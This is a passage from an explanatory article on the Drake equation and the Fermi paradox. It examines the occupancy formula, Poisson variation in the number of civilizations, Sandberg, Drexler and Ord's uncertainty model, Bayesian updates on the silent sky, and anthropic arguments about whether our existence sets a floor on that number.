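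In their 2024 paper Kipping and Lewis also corrected a flaw that the short form shares with Drake's. With a high enough birth rate or a long enough lifetime, N can exceed the number of stars. They therefore divided the Galaxy into a fixed number of places where a civilization could exist and allowed births only in empty ones. In a steady state, births in the empty places balance deaths in the occupied ones, and the occupied fraction is

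F = x / (1 + x)

where x is the birth rate per empty place divided by the death rate per occupied place. In one of their simulations x is 15, and about 94% of the places fill up. When x is small, F is almost equal to x, and the result agrees with the Drake equation.

Kipping and Lewis used this formula to argue that optimists about SETI have a fine-tuning problem. F is between 10% and 90% only if x is between 1/9 and 9, a narrow range for a ratio that could span many orders of magnitude. If x has a log-uniform distribution, F follows Haldane's U-shaped distribution. They reject values of F near 1, partly because Earth had no civilization for most of its history.

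However, a search can succeed with a much smaller F. A survey of 10,000 stars needs only about one star in 10,000 to have a detectable civilization, so x can be anywhere from 0.0001 to about 1, a range of four orders of magnitude. If x could plausibly span 20 orders of magnitude, it would have a one-in-five chance of falling in the range the optimists need, which is too likely to count as fine-tuning. The strength of the argument depends on the limits of x, which nobody knows.

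### Two meanings of a distribution for N

The birth rate and average lifetime of civilizations determine their average number, but the actual number changes whenever one appears or dies out. Glade and colleagues calculated how much it varies if civilizations appear randomly and independently at a steady average rate. The number alive at any time then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If a new civilization appears every 14 years on average and lasts for 10,000 years, the mean is 700 and the standard deviation is about 4% of the mean. If one appears every 1,000 years instead, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 31% of the mean. Kipping derived the same distribution for civilizations that face a constant risk of collapse, and confirmed it with simulations.

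For a mean of 3,500 civilizations, the Poisson standard deviation is only 59, while Maccone's inputs give 3,953. Maccone's standard deviation measures uncertainty about the average, which better data on planets or the origin of life could reduce. The Poisson standard deviation measures how much the actual number would vary over time even if the average were known exactly. Glade and colleagues proposed the Poisson calculation as a first error estimate for the Drake equation, but it covers only this variation over time and treats the factors as known.

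A full forecast of the actual number must include both the uncertainty in the expected number and the chance variation around it, and their variances add. In Maccone's example, chance raises the standard deviation by less than one civilization. Chance matters much more when N is small. For the 2023 static estimate of 3.41 civilizations, it raises the standard deviation from 2.43 to about 3.05.

The Poisson result also assumes that civilizations are independent of one another. Glade and colleagues mention that contact with a long-lived civilization could change how long others last. They also cite simulations by Branislav Vukotić and Milan Ćirković in which gamma-ray bursts, huge explosions of stars, repeatedly set back evolution across the Galaxy, so that the time life needed to evolve was highly correlated from planet to planet. Many civilizations could then appear at around the same time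 after a long period with none, and their number would vary far more than a Poisson distribution allows.

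## Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's wider uncertainties, 2018 to 2026

Maccone gave the Drake equation error bars but did not use them to calculate how surprising an empty galaxy would be. Sandberg and colleagues, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made that calculation in 2018. They cite Maccone's 2011 paper on habitable planets as an earlier example of replacing fixed factors with ranges. They say that researchers who did this wanted to make the equation more precise and did not apply their conclusions directly to the Fermi paradox.

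### Nine factors between 0 and 0.2

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord begin with an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars, in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilization arises at any one star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2, independently of the others. Setting all nine to the middle value, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10^44. But when they drew the factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21% of cases.

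The mean of N is still 100, but the median is only about 9.

These inputs are uniform, like Maccone's, so the difference lies in the width of the ranges. In Maccone's worked example, only ne, the number of suitable planets, could be close to zero. Here all nine factors can be, and the variance of ln N is 9 instead of 1.9. Maccone's example also has a higher mean, but that explains only part of the gap. If the invented galaxy had 35 times as many stars, it would match Maccone's mean of 3,500, but N would still have a 5% chance of being below 1, compared with 0.036% for Maccone's inputs.

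Maccone's own formulas would have revealed the problem. For the original nine factors, they give a 27% chance that N is below 1, close to the exact 25%. The chance of an empty galaxy is slightly lower, because a galaxy with N just below 1 may still have a civilization. The formulas' estimate of the mean, about 570, is much less accurate.

### Two ways to choose the ranges

Sandberg and colleagues first used the published point estimates they had collected for the real Drake factors. They picked one estimate at random for each of the seven factors, multiplied the seven values, and repeated this many times. The mean of N was 53 million and the median was 100, but N was below 1 in 30% of the draws. In 10% of the draws, N was below 10^−10, their threshold for being alone in the observable universe.

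This method measures ignorance by how much authors disagree, but authors can agree without knowing much. The result for the Galaxy is fairly stable, with a confidence interval of 27% to 52%. The interval for the observable universe is 0.2% to 20%, so that result depends heavily on a few very low published guesses.

They then chose ranges of their own, based on their reading of the science. Apart from fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises, every factor is log-uniform:

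| Factor | Maccone's example | Sandberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 348 to 352 billion in the Galaxy | 1 to 100 new ones a year |
| fp | 0.327 to 0.673 | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | 0 to 2 | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | 0.327 to 0.673 | Almost 0 to 1, from a lognormal rate |
| fi | 0.027 to 0.373 | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | 0.027 to 0.373 | 0.01 to 1 |
| Average lifetime | 8,300 to 11,700 years | 100 to 10 billion years |

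With these ranges the mean of N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. N has a 52% chance of being below 1 and a 38% chance of being below 10^−10.

### A rate for the origin of life

The range for fl comes from a model of how often life starts. Suppose that each cubic meter of suitable material on a planet produces life at an average rate λ per year. If the planet has a volume V of this material for t years, life starts λVt times on average. The chance that it starts at least once is

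fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

If λVt is 0.001, fl is also about 0.001. If λVt is 10 or 10^40, fl is practically 1.

Sandberg and colleagues put the uncertainty in t at about three orders of magnitude, from 10 million to 10 billion years, because life might be able to start only during a rare geological period. The uncertainty in V is at least 20 orders of magnitude, because life might need a thin film of concentrated chemicals in a heated spot or might be able to start across much of a planet's surface.

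The rate λ is the most uncertain of the three. To show how slow a chemical process can be, they use the example of proteins, long molecules that must fold into a particular shape to work. A protein that tried shapes at random would need far more than 10^200 times the age of the universe to find the right one. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do, but there was no evolution before life began.

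Sandberg, Drexler and Ord concluded that λVt is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude. They therefore gave it a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so that two standard deviations on each side of the median cover 200. They set the median at one origin of life per planet, a high value that works against their argument.

Converting this rate to a fraction produces a distribution with two peaks. About half of the time the rate is above 1 and fl is close to 1, and the rest of the time fl is usually tiny. The chance that fl lies between 0.01 and 0.99 is only 2%, and the chance that it falls within Maccone's range is about 0.4%.

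The distribution of N has the same shape. When life starts easily, N is typically in the thousands, and when it doesn't, N can be smaller than 10^−100. The central limit theorem doesn't justify a lognormal here, because fl contributes about 99% of the variance of ln N, whereas the largest contribution from any factor in Maccone's example was 52%. A lognormal with the same mean and variance of ln N would have a mean of more than 10^900 civilizations, in a galaxy with fewer than 10^12 stars.

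### Updating on the Fermi observation

These probabilities leave out the Fermi observation. To include it, Sandberg and colleagues used Bayes' rule. They multiplied the probability of each value of N by the chance of seeing nothing if that value is correct, and rescaled the results to add up to one. The effect depends on what exactly astronomers would have noticed, so they tried four versions:

| What no one has found | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median fl | Median L (years) |
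|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| A civilization among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| A civilization within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10^−6 | 450,000 |
| A civilization that uses most of its galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10^−19 | 900,000 |
| A civilization that has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10^−38 | 1 million |

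Searching 1,000 stars changes little. Even a million civilizations would mean only one for every 300,000 stars, so the search would miss them all 99.7% of the time. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, similarly find that 65 years of radio silence would be unsurprising under many assumptions, even if life takes no more than 10 billion years to start on an average planet.

The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence, because most estimates of the time needed to settle the Galaxy are around 10 million years. But the 99.6% figure assumes that settlement is possible and that we would notice it. If there is an even chance that this assumption is wrong, the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy is only about two-thirds.

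Several of the printed formulas for these updates cannot be the ones behind the results. For the search within a distance d, the paper gives the chance of seeing nothing as

1 − e^(−4π(N/V)d³/3)

where V is now the volume of the Galaxy. This is actually the chance that at least one civilization is within range, which rises with N. The correct factor is its complement, e^(−4π(N/V)d³/3). The formula for starlight does not contain N at all, as the software company Lumina noticed when it rebuilt the model. The one for settlement never falls below two-thirds, so it could raise 52% to at most 62%. Its first term alone, the chance that no civilization arose early enough to have filled the Galaxy by now, gives results close to the published ones.

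All four updates lower fl far more than L, the average lifetime of a civilization. They shift probability from the upper hump of fl's distribution to the lower one, where N is tiny whatever L is. In those cases the silence is no reason to lower L, so the distribution of L hardly changes. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that an empty sky is only weak evidence that civilizations like ours soon die out. This conclusion would not hold if the uncertainty in the steps before technology fell below about seven orders of magnitude, or if fc, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, turned out to be as uncertain as fl.

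### Is the range for the origin of life too wide?

Lumina called the range for fl "implausibly large." Its rebuilt model gave a 48% chance that N is below 1, compared with 52% in the original, and Lumina could not explain the difference. The likely cause is a difference in units. Lumina entered the standard deviation as 50 natural-log units, or about 22 orders of magnitude, so the range it criticized was less than half as wide as the original, which used 50 orders of magnitude. The model gives 48% with the narrower width and 52% with the wider one.

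Replacing it with a much milder assumption still leaves a fair chance of an empty galaxy. With fl fixed at 16%, Lumina found a 17% chance that N is below 1, and with a distribution that averages 9%, it found 23%. Even if life arises on every suitable planet, the ranges for the other factors alone imply about a 10% chance that N is below 1.

However, the observable universe can be empty only if fl is extremely small. With fl at 16% and every other factor at the bottom of its range, N would be about 1.6 × 10^−6. The observable universe has nearly 70 billion times as many stars as the Galaxy, so it would still contain about 100,000 civilizations. When Sandberg and colleagues set every factor except fl to the most optimistic published value, they still found a 41% chance that N is below 1 and a 32% chance that it is below 10^−10.

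The main question is how much probability to give to life being astronomically rare. The protein example shows that a blind chemical search can take absurdly long, but not that life began with one. It is a good reason to take minute values of fl seriously, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to give them a probability of 50% or 10%. With 10%, the chance that N is below 1 would be about 19%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe would be at most 10%. Both are far above the 4 in 10^44 that follows from treating N = 100 as certain, so the argument against the paradox would still hold even though the headline figures would not.

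Some scientists argue that fl must be high because life appeared on Earth within about 500 million years of the planet's formation. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare several ways to weigh this fact. In the simplest, life has to start within Earth's first 4.5 billion years for anyone to be here now. If λ is now the rate for the whole planet, per billion years, the likelihood of a start after 0.5 billion years is

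λe^(−0.5λ) / (1 − e^(−4.5λ))

This is highest when λ is about 2, but only 3.3 times as high as when the rate is close to zero. If the rate is extremely low, then on the rare planets where life begins in time to produce observers, it is about equally likely to begin at any point in the period, so it has about a one in nine chance of beginning in the first ninth. An early start therefore slightly favors higher rates but cannot rule out extremely low ones.

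### Does our existence set a floor on N?

Kipping and Lewis call our existence a "completely useless datum" for estimating the number of civilizations in the Galaxy, because anyone who makes the estimate must live where life arose. By their argument, the fact that the Galaxy has at least one civilization does not rule out an expected number of 10^−100.

Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, illustrate this with an urn of red and white balls. Someone draws balls while you sleep and wakes you only when a white one appears. When you wake, you know the urn contained a white ball, but not whether white balls are common.

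They also calculated how much can be inferred about fl from the existence of life on Earth, assuming 10 million habitable planets in the Galaxy and a minimum fl of 10^−15. Starting from a log-uniform distribution, they were 95% confident that fl is above one in ten million. Starting from a distribution that favors low values, they could say with the same confidence only that fl is above 2.5 × 10^−15, barely higher than the assumed minimum.

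Baak and Snoek take the opposite side, following Daniel Whitmire, who argues that evidence should be given the probability it had before it occurred. If a coin lands heads ten times in a row, the chance of this with a fair coin is still 1 in 1,024 after the tosses. Similarly, if M is the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−M). This is below 5% when M is below 0.051, so Baak and Snoek exclude those values. The corresponding lower limit on N, for the Galaxy, is 8 × 10^−13.

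They then reran the 2018 model with and without this floor:

| | N below 1 in the Galaxy | M below 1 in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Original result | 52% | 38% |
| Rerun | 48% | 26% |
| Rerun with floor | 32% | 2.4% |

The rerun differs from the original as expected, given the narrower range of 22 orders of magnitude. With the full 50 orders of magnitude, the floor would leave about 23% for the Galaxy and 1.6% for the observable universe.

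Baak and Snoek also report a 42% chance that other civilizations exist in the observable universe, which comes from a separate calculation. If M is exactly 1, the chance of at least two civilizations, given that there is at least one, is

(1 − 2e^(−1)) / (1 − e^(−1)) ≈ 0.42

They chose M = 1 as the simplest estimate from a single known case. The chance would be 2.5% with M at 0.051 and 92.5% with M at 4, so the 42% mostly reflects the choice of M = 1.

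The weak point in their argument is its use of the observable universe. Kipping and Lewis had already considered and rejected a floor of this kind, because the whole universe appears to be much larger than the part we can see. Most regions the size of ours could be empty, and we would still have to be in one that is not. Baak and Snoek reject a floor based on the Galaxy alone because stars elsewhere could also have produced a civilization. The same reasoning applies to stars too distant for their light to have reached us.

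Brewer and colleagues, who include Lewis, give this position a firmer basis and concede that our existence is not quite useless. They imagine an observer called Alice. The chance that someone with exactly Alice's memories exists is proportional to the number of observers in the universe. The chance that Alice, out of all those observers, is the one whose evidence is under consideration is one divided by that number. The two effects cancel, except that there must be at least one observer. If the universe has n suitable places and each has a chance p of producing observers, the likelihood is proportional to

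1 − (1 − p)^n

Leaving out the division would make our existence strong evidence for abundant life. Brewer and colleagues consider it absurd that Alice could start with a log-uniform distribution for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet and, without looking at the sky, become 99.9% sure that this chance is above one in a thousand.

They use the same formula as Baak and Snoek, but n is the number of places in the whole universe. If the universe is 10^20 times larger than the observable part, the floor falls by a factor of 10^20, and the 2.4% in the rerun becomes about 21%. If the universe is infinite, there is no floor. The dispute matters less for the Galaxy, where even the highest of these floors leaves a 23% to 32% chance that N is below 1.
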